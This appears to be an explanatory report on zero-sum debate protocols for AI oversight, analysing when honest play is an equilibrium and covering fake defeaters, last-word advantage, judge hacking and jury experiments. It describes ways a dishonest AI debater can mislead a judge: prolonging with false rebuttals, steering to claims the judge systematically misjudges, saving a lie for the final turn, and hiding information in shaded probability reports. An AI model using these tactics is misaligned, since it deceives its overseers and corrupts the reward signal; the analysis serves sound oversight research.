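# Zero-sum debate protocols for AI oversight and whether honest play is an equilibrium

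## What is a debate protocol, and what does it mean for honesty to be an equilibrium?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict sets the debaters' rewards. A debate protocol is the set of rules that determine who speaks when, what a debater may say, when the debate ends and how the verdict turns into reward. Machine-learning researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote; *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. In a judged debate, persuasion decides the outcome, so how well the method works depends heavily on whether the truth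 is the easier side to argue.

Debate is meant to address a problem with how AI systems are rewarded in training. Developers train these systems partly by scoring what they produce and making high-scoring behaviour more common. This works well when outputs are easy to check, as with computer code that must pass a set of tests, but badly when the judge cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire social science research project. The agent may have computed hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then built its paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly, but someone still has to assign a reward. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

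Irving and his co-authors start from the observation that judging a piece of work is often easier than doing it, and that judging a criticism is often easier than judging the thing criticised. A person who cannot find the error in a long proof may still recognise it once somebody points to the line. The criticism may also be wrong, in which case somebody has to criticise it in turn. A debate continues in this way until it reaches a claim that the judge can check.

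### The 2018 game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

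The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating club, nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both can defend the true answer. After training, the debate is optional, because the developers can ask the trained system for its answer and stop at step 2.

The argument for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

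The intuition behind *AI safety via debate* (2018) is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. In an informal version of the game, two people looked at a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog to a third person, who could not see it. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar might say that the green is a blade of grass, but must then explain why there is no green just above or below the rectangle. The honest player tended to win, and according to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance.

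The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. When shown six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels between them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not. These results are encouraging, but they test the central claim narrowly. The debaters could not say anything false about a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only through its choice of pixels. A search algorithm with full access to the judge picked the moves, so the debaters did not have to learn to play.

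### Defeaters, last words and scoring rules

An exchange in Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. Someone who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. The first debater says to buy a kitten. The second objects that the finder may soon have to move, and that the next apartment might not allow pets. The second debater suggests buying a box of donuts for the office each day until the money runs out, which would make the finder popular. The judge likes this. The first debater answers that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten if the finder couldn't keep it, and that the finder's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge goes back to favoring the kitten, and the second debater concedes.

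Both of those replies are defeaters, meaning that each convinces the judge that the previous argument fails. Because this definition depends only on the judge's reaction, a reply can be a defeater even if the argument it attacks is sound. Such a reply is a fake defeater. Suppose that the second debater, instead of conceding, had claimed that Sally is allergic to cats, when in truth she has kept cats for years. If the judge believed this, the claim would be a fake defeater. The first debater could rebut it by mentioning Sally's cats, but only with a turn left to do so. If the debate ended first, the false claim would stand, and the second debater would benefit from having made a final statement that nobody could answer. This benefit is the last-word advantage. Continuing to argue with fake defeaters after running out of honest points is called prolongation. The alternative is a concession,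 in which the debater declares that it has no further reply, and the debate, or that branch of it, ends.

The incentive to prolong a debate depends on the scoring rule. Under a zero-sum rule, one debater's gain always equals the other's loss. (The debaters' probabilities of winning add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the total zero without changing either debater's preferences.) Irving and colleagues wanted this opposition. They considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but worried that the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded, because nobody has an independent test of honesty.

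Debate protocols also differ in when they score. With terminal scoring, a single verdict at the end of the debate decides the whole reward. In the kitten exchange, the first debater would take everything, even though the judge briefly favored donuts. With incremental scoring, debaters earn points after each statement, so the donut reply would earn something even though it was later rebutted. Incremental scoring may or may not be zero-sum. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a zero-sum version in which one debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. In every round, the prover gains or loses an amount and the estimator receives exactly the opposite. Demski's rule is also incremental, but it is not zero-sum, because a refuted debater loses more than its opponent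 gains.

Terminal scoring does not have to be all-or-nothing either. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a zero-sum version in which the judge reaches a numerical estimate, and each debater scores higher the closer its own answer is to that estimate and the further away its opponent's answer is.

### Equilibrium

In game theory, a debater's strategy specifies what it would say at every point the debate could reach. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. An honest equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which both strategies are honest.

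Equilibrium matters here because developers would train debaters by having a model argue against copies of itself and reinforcing whatever wins, in the hope that training converges to an equilibrium. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this convergence one step in a structured argument that a system is safe. They specify that the equilibrium must concern the model's whole policy, meaning how it plays across all debates, which determines how it plays in any single debate.

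An equilibrium is strict if a player who departs from it alone always does worse, and weak if the player never does better but may do equally well. In the earlier example, the second debater has no honest answer left just after the reply about Sally. Under terminal scoring, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, conceding gives −1. If the opponent is certain to expose every fake defeater, arguing on also gives −1, so the debater loses nothing by lying and honesty is at best a weak equilibrium. Suppose instead that one attempt in ten ends with a fake defeater standing. Arguing on is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, which is better than −1, so the honest pair is no longer an equilibrium. A large enough penalty for exposed fakes would make conceding strictly better at this point.

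Kovařík and Carey recall a standard theorem that every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. So if a zero-sum protocol has both an honest equilibrium and a dishonest one, the average rewards are the same in both, and a developer watching only those averages could not tell which one training had found.

The value also determines which answer a debater opens with, because each pair of answers leads to an argument with its own value. A debater that argues optimally picks the answer that leads to the better value, so it opens with the truth if and only if the truth is easier to defend in the argument that follows. These values can be found by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003) describe in *Game Theory*. One finds the best final move, takes it as given, then finds the best move before it,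 and so on back to the start. In a debate of fixed length, any misleading claims the judge would accept from the last speaker therefore affect every earlier choice.

Recent proofs establish two guarantees that are stronger than an equilibrium or different from it. In textbooks, a dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. The debate literature uses the term for a strategy that secures a win whatever the opponent does. The two meanings agree for a debater who can secure a win, since no payoff is higher. Li and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other attacks the breakdown. If the claim is true, its defender can always win by playing honestly, and if it is false, the honest critic wins with overwhelming probability. The guarantee applies only to the debater with the truth on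 its side and doesn't determine how the other will play while losing.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see it and pick a best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for this setting, with the prover as leader. They show that for every strategy the prover might adopt, the estimator has a reply that keeps the prover from profiting by wrong answers, on average over the questions. The reply can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways, so the result does not guarantee a single estimator strategy that works against every prover. Li and colleagues consider the Stackelberg guarantee much weaker than a guarantee of such a single strategy, and also expect it to make training less stable.

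### Three questions about honesty

People use "honesty is an equilibrium" to answer at least three questions: whether the honest answer wins, whether every statement in the debate is honest, and whether a beaten debater stops.

The hope in the 2018 paper was that both debaters would try to tell the truth throughout, in their statements as well as their answers. The formal work since then mostly covers answers. Kovařík and Carey measure a protocol by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both sides play optimally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the debater who answers the questions gets almost all of them right. Buhl and colleagues define honesty itself as giving correct answers. This standard is reasonable if only the answer will be used after training, but it is lower than the word "honesty" suggests.

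True statements do not guarantee a true answer. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, debaters can only reveal true facts, yet the judge can still end up badly wrong if the question depends on more facts than the debate has room for. In the digit experiment, the liar won about one game in nine without misreporting a pixel. A correct answer also does not guarantee that the debaters were honest in reaching it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because the judge's own estimates are imprecise. A debater can therefore shade its reports within that tolerance to convey information about something unrelated, and still win with the right answer. The amount of information conveyed this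 way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a mathematical result about what the rules permit, and it does not show whether trained debaters would behave this way.

Stopping is the least studied of the three. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater resigns when it no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. A debater that has run out of honest replies therefore doesn't have to resign if it can still think of a plausible falsehood. Suppose the second debater tells twenty lies, starting with the story about Sally's allergy, and the first debater exposes them all. The kitten wins, as it should, but the second debater gets the same reward as if it had conceded at once. The protocol reached the right answer without teaching the loser to stop, and a less reliable judge would have had twenty chances to go wrong.

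In the comments under Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah granted that a dishonest debater would keep arguing in this way but did not see why that should matter, since the debater could keep arguing and still lose. Demski replied that it was a rational departure from honesty, so honesty was not an equilibrium. Shah was asking which answer wins, while Demski was asking whether the losing debater stops. How much they really disagree depends on how often a fake defeater remains unrefuted when the debate ends.

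## When does the honest debater win, and when can no rule tell honesty from dishonesty?

The clearest case for honesty in a zero-sum debate is a proof that Rohin Shah gave in the comments under Demski's 2020 essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. It covers questions whose true answer has an argument tree, in which the answer splits into subclaims and each subclaim splits again, down to statements that the judge can check directly, called leaves.

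The proof relies on an assumption that Shah calls weak factored cognition. It holds if every question with a correct answer has a tree of claims in which the judge can confirm each leaf, and can confirm each higher claim assuming the subclaims under it are true. The judge must also never accept a false claim when the answers under it are correct. Some other oversight methods rely on a stronger version, which also requires the human to find the tree. In a debate the debaters have to find it, so the judge has to do less and the AI systems have to do more.

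### The tree proof

Suppose the debaters take turns, with no limit on the number of rounds, and the first debater gives the true answer.

1. The first debater states the answer and the top layer of its tree: the answer is A, because the answers to these two subquestions are A1 and A2.
2. The second debater either concedes or disputes one of the subclaims.
3. The first debater defends the disputed subclaim in the same way, by stating the layer beneath it.
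4. Every round takes play one layer further down. Since the tree is finite, a second debater that never concedes eventually arrives at a leaf. The judge checks the leaf and finds it true, and the first debater wins.

The second debater chooses the path, but every path through a tree of true claims ends at a true leaf, so an honest first debater always wins. No other strategy can do better, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the first debater. The second debater loses whatever it does, so the proof doesn't constrain its strategy.

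Shah extended the result to debates in which both sides move at once and neither can claim the truth first. He wrote that, by a similar argument, an honest debater has at least a 50% chance of winning against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, because both debaters could adopt it and their chances would add up to more than 100%. Two honest debaters therefore each have exactly a 50% chance, and neither can improve it by changing strategy, so honest play by both is an equilibrium. Demski had expected debaters in this setting to vary their answers at random, since two debaters who give the same answer can only draw. He later accepted that they would prefer a draw to a loss, but was not convinced that the worse answer would lose. If the debater defending it can attack the better answer and keep the exchange going, the result may still depend on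 who speaks last.

### A small tree, and the comparison with PSPACE

Irving and colleagues illustrate this kind of descent with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a version small enough to do by hand, the debaters count the primes from 0 to 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If the first debater says seven, it must then split the range into halves and give a count for each, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. The true counts add up to six, so at least one of the debater's counts must be wrong, and the second debater disputes a wrong one.

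| Disputed range | Claimed number of primes | Claimed split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and the first debater loses. If the first debater had said six, the correct count, it would have been right about the final number whichever ranges the second debater disputed. Either way, the judge does four additions and one primality test instead of sixteen primality tests. The difference grows quickly with the size of the problem. For numbers of up to 64 binary digits, an unaided judge would need about 18 billion billion tests, while the debate takes 64 rounds.

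Irving and his co-authors generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater may show it a proposed solution, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If a second debater may reply, it can decide whether some proposal survives every objection. Each further turn adds another layer of proposal and objection. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE, and so is perfect play in Go with a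 limit on the number of moves.

"AI safety via debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because every such problem can be written as a two-player game. The answer is yes exactly when the first player can reach a final position that the judge accepts, however the second player replies.

The 2018 paper presents this as an analogy, not as a prediction that trainable systems will reach all of PSPACE. Li and colleagues point out that the second debater has to work out which subclaim is false, which may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did. The difference would not matter to debaters with unlimited computing power, but real ones might be unable to search the tree.

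Demski doubted that the judge should trust unchallenged claims. In the prime game, the judge accepts "4 in 0–7" without counting because the second debater would have challenged a false figure. This is sensible once both debaters play well, but early in training many unchallenged claims are false, and Demski did not want a judge who had to assume they were true. He thought that debate with a judge who weighs each claim on its merits could solve only problems in NP. Another commenter objected that such a judge would need exponentially many debates to reach a good answer whose explanation is exponentially large. Demski accepted the restriction to problems with short explanations, and suggested that developers could later freeze a trained debate system and let the judge consult it about harder problems.

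He also questioned whether a fast, reliable algorithm is a good stand-in for a person. Someone choosing a delivery route on an AI system's advice might approve any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length, even though checking a route is easy. Shah agreed that the PSPACE result proves nothing about such messy questions. He used it to get a rough sense of how far debate might extend a judge's abilities.

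### What the proof needs

Shah's proof has four conditions:

- The true answer has a finite tree, which the first debater can find.
- The debate has enough rounds to reach a leaf.
- The judge checks leaves correctly and never passes a false step when the subanswers are true.
- The opponent has to attack the first debater's tree and cannot build a separate argument instead.

Some true answers have no tree of arguments to support them. Demski's example was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, no argument of any length could establish this today, so a debater who said "fish" could not defend it. Shah replied that the honest answer is that nobody can tell from present information. If the opponent disputes this, the honest debater can challenge it to do better, and it will fail. Irving and colleagues similarly would have the judge reward a debater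 who admits to not knowing, but only if that debater can defend the admission, since otherwise pleading ignorance would win every debate.

The same device helps when a tree is too deep for the debate. Irving and colleagues consider a board game that may last longer than the 100 moves the debate allows. One debater claims that the game cannot be settled in 100 moves. The two then play, one trying to win quickly and the other trying to delay. A win within 100 moves refutes the claim; otherwise it stands.

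Deep trees can often be made shallower. If an argument has a thousand sequential steps, a debater can state the conclusion reached at the halfway point and let the opponent choose which half to dispute. Ten rounds of this isolate a single step. The method works well for calculations but badly for processes that involve chance. A dishonest debater simulating a random process can pick outcomes that make each step plausible but the whole sequence extremely improbable, so no single step is wrong. Shah doubted that every question has a tree shallow enough for a debate of fixed length. Another participant in the thread, who had worked on later debate rules, argued that the length limit matters only when no answer has a shallow enough tree, because an answer that has one will beat any that doesn't.

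### "2+2 is 5"

Demski accepted Shah's proof only if the opponent must attack the first debater's tree, and he used an arithmetic example to show why this condition matters. The honest debater says that 2+2 is 4, because 2−1 is 1, 2+1 is 3, and 1+3 is 4. The opponent replies that 2+2 is 5, because 2+3 is 6 and 2+2 must be one less, without disputing any of the honest debater's steps.

The honest debater asks which of its three subclaims is wrong. The opponent replies that it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows there must be an error somewhere, perhaps deep in a huge tree. It then asks the honest debater to find the error in the opponent's argument. That error is the claim that 2+3 is 6. But if the honest debater disputes it, the opponent can say that 2+3 is 6 because 2+4 is 7, that 2+4 is 7 because 2+5 is 8, and so on for as long as the debate lasts. Each step would be valid if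 the claim beneath it were true. A judge who insists on valid steps has nothing to reject, because the argument never reaches a leaf.

In an endless debate, the honest debater could ask how deep the opponent's tree goes and hold the opponent to the answer. But in a finite debate of unknown length, the opponent can name a very large number or avoid the question. Although the honest debater's tree is finite and the opponent's isn't, this helps only if the debate follows the honest debater's tree.

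The 2018 game leaves this mostly to the judge. Irving and colleagues say that a debater that drops the disputed line of argument and starts another should lose. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and is losing to an opponent that recommends Bali. If the Alaska debater then proposes Hawaii, it has admitted defeat. This rule covers a debater that changes its answer, but the opponent in Demski's example keeps the same answer throughout. Shah preferred rules that require each side to dispute the other's argument, and added that a protocol could explore both arguments in parallel with twice the resources.

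### Does every bad argument have a defeater?

Demski's essay starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would badly violate a person's values, there must be a way to explain this to them. Demski extends the idea to arguments. He proposes that if an argument is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad that would convince the judge, and if that explanation is itself bad, the same is true of it. He does not claim that this is clearly true, but he asks what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe.

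One commenter answered that a debater may be able to describe a flaw without the judge being able to see that the description fits the argument. Another imagined a person with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics who spends a week with two superintelligent tutors before a mathematical test. One tutor wants to raise the person's score and the other wants to lower it, and the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected a poor result, because a few well-chosen half-truths can ruin an understanding that takes a long time to build. These objections have some force because the assumption is about what a judge could come to see, and a good explanation may need more patience or background than the judge has.

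Shah first thought that the assumption was enough to make honesty an equilibrium even without trees. He argued that an honest debater would always have a defeater available, and so would have at least as many options as a dishonest one. Demski pointed out that this is true only while the opponent is lying. There is no honest defeater against a true argument, so an honest debater may have fewer options than a dishonest one. The assumption guarantees that every fake defeater has an answer, but it does not limit how many fake defeaters there are.

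### How long can the fake defeaters last?

In the first of Shah's three cases, every chain of defeaters ends before the debate does. For example, a true claim might be followed by a fake defeater on turn 2, an honest refutation on turn 3, another fake defeater on turn 4, and a refutation with no convincing reply on turn 5. The honest debater wins any debate of at least five turns, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If the debate stopped after turn 4, the same claim would lose under terminal scoring. The chains therefore need to be short enough to end within the debate.

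In the intermediate case, most chains end in time but some do not, and honesty is usually the better strategy. When a chain continues, a debater can sometimes do just as well by switching from an honest strategy to a dishonest one. A sufficiently capable debater would also have reason to steer the debate toward topics where convincing replies never run out, a danger Demski raised later in the thread.

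In the worst case, every argument, honest or not, has a defeater, so no chain of arguments ever ends. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can then make honesty the unique equilibrium. Under Demski's assumptions, honesty is distinguishable because at least some honest arguments have no defeater. Without that difference, the debaters are playing a game in which every statement can be defeated, so for any honest strategy there should be another that earns the same and is dishonest at least some of the time.

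Shah gave this argument informally, but it holds up once its premises are explicit. Suppose that a defeater always convinces the judge, that debaters can find one whenever one exists, and that rewards depend only on the judge's reactions. If an honest debater replaces a true statement with a falsehood that gets the same reaction, the opponent can defeat either one, with the same effect on the score. The replacement therefore doesn't lower the debater's reward, so an honest equilibrium will have a partly dishonest counterpart. Heavier penalties make no difference, because they apply equally to defeated truths and defeated lies. The argument requires a convincing falsehood to be available at some point, but this seems a safe assumption if the judge can be persuaded to reject any statement.

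Shah's argument rules out only a unique honest equilibrium. An honest equilibrium may still exist, and training might find it, but the scoring rule would provide no reason to expect that. The argument also depends heavily on the premise that defeaters always work. Suppose instead that each claim gets one reply, that an honest refutation of a false claim convinces the judge 90% of the time, and that the best fake refutation of a true claim does so 30% of the time. Every claim is still open to attack, but a true one survives with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.1, so an ordinary win-or-lose rule is enough to favour the truth. The argument would also fail if the rewards could depend on something outside the debate, such as a reliable way of detecting deception inside the AI system.

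Shah suspected that, in the worst case, either the second debater would concede as soon as the first had spoken, or the two would keep defeating each other until the debate ended and the last speaker won. Developers could detect the second pattern by asking the judge's opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues recommend. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate is not working. Immediate concession is harder to interpret, because an honest debater would also concede to an opponent who opened with the truth.

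### Lies that exist but are hard to find

Demski thought it prudent to assume that for any true claim, some string of words would convince the judge it was false. He hoped that such strings are much harder to find than honest refutations. He conceded to Shah that, under this assumption, nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one for sufficiently intelligent debaters. But debaters in training are not perfectly intelligent, and they might reach honest play first and stay there.

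The idea is that training changes a model in small steps, so a debater that has learned to argue honestly would lie badly at first. Its opponent would expose the lies, and training would push it back towards honesty. To win by lying, it would have to learn the whole skill in one step. Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could support the claim that debate leads to honest behaviour in practice.

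Accepting this reply means giving up the original hope that honesty would be the best strategy for debaters of any ability, so that more capable systems would, if anything, play more honestly. If debaters are honest only because lies are hard to find, a debater that gets better at searching may stop being honest. The equilibrium analysis doesn't show when this would happen, and the answer may depend on the training method. Demski acknowledged much of this, writing that making the argument explicit had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate. He had been assuming that convincing fake defeaters don't exist, and the weaker assumption, that they are hard to find during training, would be difficult to establish.

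### Judges who make the same mistake every time

The tree proof also requires a judge who never accepts a false step. No human or AI judge meets this standard, so it matters what kind of mistakes they make. Irving and colleagues were already worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's prior beliefs. One remedy they suggested was a majority vote of several judges. This helps when the judges err independently. If three such judges each err 20% of the time, the majority errs about 10% of the time.

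Using several judges does not help when they all make the same mistake, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate to it. Suppose the task is to count the primes below 128, and the judge is right about every number except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. A dishonest first debater can claim one prime too many and place the extra one at 91. Its opponent correctly disputes the half with the false count in each round until only 91 is left, and the judge rules for the liar. An honest first debater also loses, because a dishonest opponent can steer the dispute to 91 in the same way. The liar wins in either position even though the judge is wrong about fewer than 1% of the numbers.

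Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse this kind of exploitation in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to a summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the paper shows that systematic judge errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also predict that larger juries will not help if their members share a bias, and they stress that judges need to be reliable on any claim a debater could steer them to, rather than on average.

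There is some evidence that people tend to err in predictable directions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined judges' written explanations from 196 trials in which one debater used a biased argument. The judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. They seemed to do better when they relied on physical evidence, though the samples were small and the cases varied in difficulty.

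Carro and colleagues tested juries by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of human judges. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Accuracy rose from 43% to 63% when the researchers pooled the verdicts by majority vote, and from 46% to 65% when they weighted the votes by confidence.

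AI juries gained much less. With three copies of one model, voting accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, which could easily be chance, and seven copies did not do reliably better than three. Discussion helped only when the jury contained different models. Mixed juries of seven improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, while juries of seven identical models fell from 51% to 48%, though that may also be chance. Identical judges tended to go along with the majority. Those in a minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries, judges in a minority abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

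These results fit the prediction about shared bias, but using different models may not be enough to remove it. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct, and formed every possible three-member jury from five of them, ten in all. The best jury scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. *SLMJury* suggests that a jury whose members err on different questions might do better, but choosing its members would require knowing in advance which questions each would get wrong.

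Nobody has yet shown that a mixed jury withstands a debater looking for claims that every juror would get wrong. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed AI juries, and the mixed juries in their discussions differed in the judges' assigned personas as well as in the models. The researchers also chose the statements that the debaters defended, so the debaters could not search for such claims.

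## Why would a debater with no honest point left keep arguing?

The losing debater has the most reason to look for claims that the judge gets wrong. If debaters are scored only on whether they win or lose at the end, conceding guarantees a loss. Another statement, true or false, cannot worsen that result and may lead to a win, because the opponent may have no good answer or the debate may end before the opponent can reply.

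In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued that a dishonest player in a zero-sum debate has reason to try to rebut every honest argument, even if its chance of winning is slim. In the comments he put that chance at 50%, since the two sides could keep reversing the verdict until one of them happened to speak last. Most contests of endurance discourage holding out because it costs money, as when strikers lose wages or litigants pay lawyers. A debate scored only on its final outcome has no such deterrent, because the debater faces no added penalty for each further lie.

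Shah replied that a debater could keep arguing and still lose. This holds if chains of defeaters end before the debate does. He accepted that real AI systems might sometimes fail to find the honest answer and do better by making things up, but he saw this as a failure to reach equilibrium. When the debaters take turns, he expected the first to be honest and the second to do whatever gave it a chance of winning. He thought developers could just use the first debater. This is harder if one model plays both parts in training, because it would have to learn to lie in one role without carrying the habit into the other.

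### The chance of speaking last

A simple model shows how much depends on the supply of fake defeaters. The numbers are this report's own calculations and use the random stopping rule from Demski's essay. After each turn, the debate stops with probability p. When it stops, the judge sides with whoever made the latest convincing statement. One debater has no honest reply left but can still produce fake defeaters. Its opponent convincingly refutes each one if the debate continues.

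Let W be the beaten debater's chance of winning just before it speaks. With chance p, the debate stops after its turn and it wins. Otherwise the opponent replies. If the debate continues after that turn too, the beaten debater is back where it started. So, if it never runs out of fakes,

W = p + (1 − p)² × W, which gives W = 1/(2 − p).

At p = 0.1, a debate lasts ten more turns on average, and W is 1/1.9, or 0.526, which is slightly above one half because the beaten debater speaks first. Demski's 50% is the limit as p approaches zero.

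If the debater has only k fakes left, it wins if the debate stops just after one of them. Adding up those chances gives

W = (1 − (1 − p)^(2k))/(2 − p).

| Chance of stopping after each turn | 1 fake | 3 fakes | 10 fakes | Unlimited fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Lengthening the debate cuts the chance of winning from 0.66 to 0.03 for a debater with three fakes, but it hardly helps against a debater that never runs out. The benefit depends on the number of fakes relative to the length of the debate. Still, every chance in the table is above zero and conceding wins nothing, so the beaten debater should keep arguing in every case.

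The same numbers can be used to test Shah's reply. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a debater opens with a false answer against an opponent that opens with the true one. Once the debater's honest replies run out, its expected reward is 2W − 1. At p = 0.1, this is −0.8 with one fake, about −0.5 with three and about −0.08 with ten. Opening with the true answer would instead lead to a draw, worth 0. The truth is therefore the better opening with one, three or ten fakes, as Shah held, but with ten the advantage is so small that training might not pick it up. With unlimited fakes, the false answer does slightly better.

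Demski later added a note to his essay calling his analysis "pretty weird", because a new scoring rule cannot help if a dishonest player can argue forever. That concession applies to the last column of the table. If the supply of fake arguments is limited, honest arguments outlast dishonest ones, but the losing debater still has a reason to lie.

### When the debaters know the length

The game in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper has a fixed number of statements, so both debaters know who will speak last. In the paper's holiday example, the first debater recommends Alaska and objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

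Suppose the debate ends there, and the passport office has in fact closed its expedited service. The judge chooses Bali, and the first debater cannot correct the error. The second debater needed only one false rebuttal and could be sure it would work. If the debate had instead had a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, the same lie would have won one time in ten. A debater that knows it has the last turn can even fill its earlier turns with irrelevant remarks and save its one good lie for the end.

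The debater who speaks second to last, by contrast, never wins by arguing on if the opponent can refute every fake argument, so it gets the same payoff as if it had conceded. A known length therefore gives the whole last-word advantage to whoever speaks last. If a coin toss decides the order and both sides can always find a convincing reply, each wins half the time, regardless of which is right.

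### Why one point per defeat does not help

Demski considered and rejected an obvious remedy, which was to score each exchange separately. Each convincing defeater would earn its speaker one point and take one from the opponent, so a debater that was already behind might concede to avoid losing more.

In the table below, the second debater in the $100 bill debate lies about Sally's allergy instead of conceding.

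| Turn | Statement | Points for second debater | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First debater: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second: you may have to move, so buy donuts | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | First: Sally would take the kitten | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Second: Sally is allergic to cats (false) | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | First: Sally has kept cats for years | −1 | 0 |

Because the defeats alternate, each gain cancels the loss before it. After another twenty turns the total would still be 0 or 1, depending only on who spoke last. In an exchange like this, the rule gives the debaters the same incentives as terminal scoring, with smaller stakes, even though it appears to reward every step.

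After turn 3 the second debater could concede and finish with 0. If it tells one lie instead, it keeps the point if the debate stops at once and loses it again otherwise. On average the lie earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

or a tenth of a point at p = 0.1. In Demski's terms, the possibility of an early end reduces the penalty for lying from a full point to 1 − p, which is less than the point that the lie earns. With unlimited fakes, the average gain is 1/(2 − p), the same expression as before.

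A debater gains more from lying if the opponent sometimes fails to refute the lie. If play continues with chance 1 − p, and the opponent then convincingly refutes a fake argument with chance r, one lie earns 1 − r(1 − p) points on average. With r = 0.9 and p = 0.1, that is 0.19 points. Demski proposed deducting two points from the loser while still awarding one to the winner, which is no longer zero-sum. He thought some zero-sum rule might also remove the incentive to lie, but he had not found one.

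### Weak equilibrium and the spread of lying

Under these rules, honest play is an equilibrium only if a debater gains nothing by lying. This is the case, for example, when the debate continues until neither side has anything to add and the honest side refutes every fake argument. Even then the equilibrium is weak, because the debater loses nothing by lying either.

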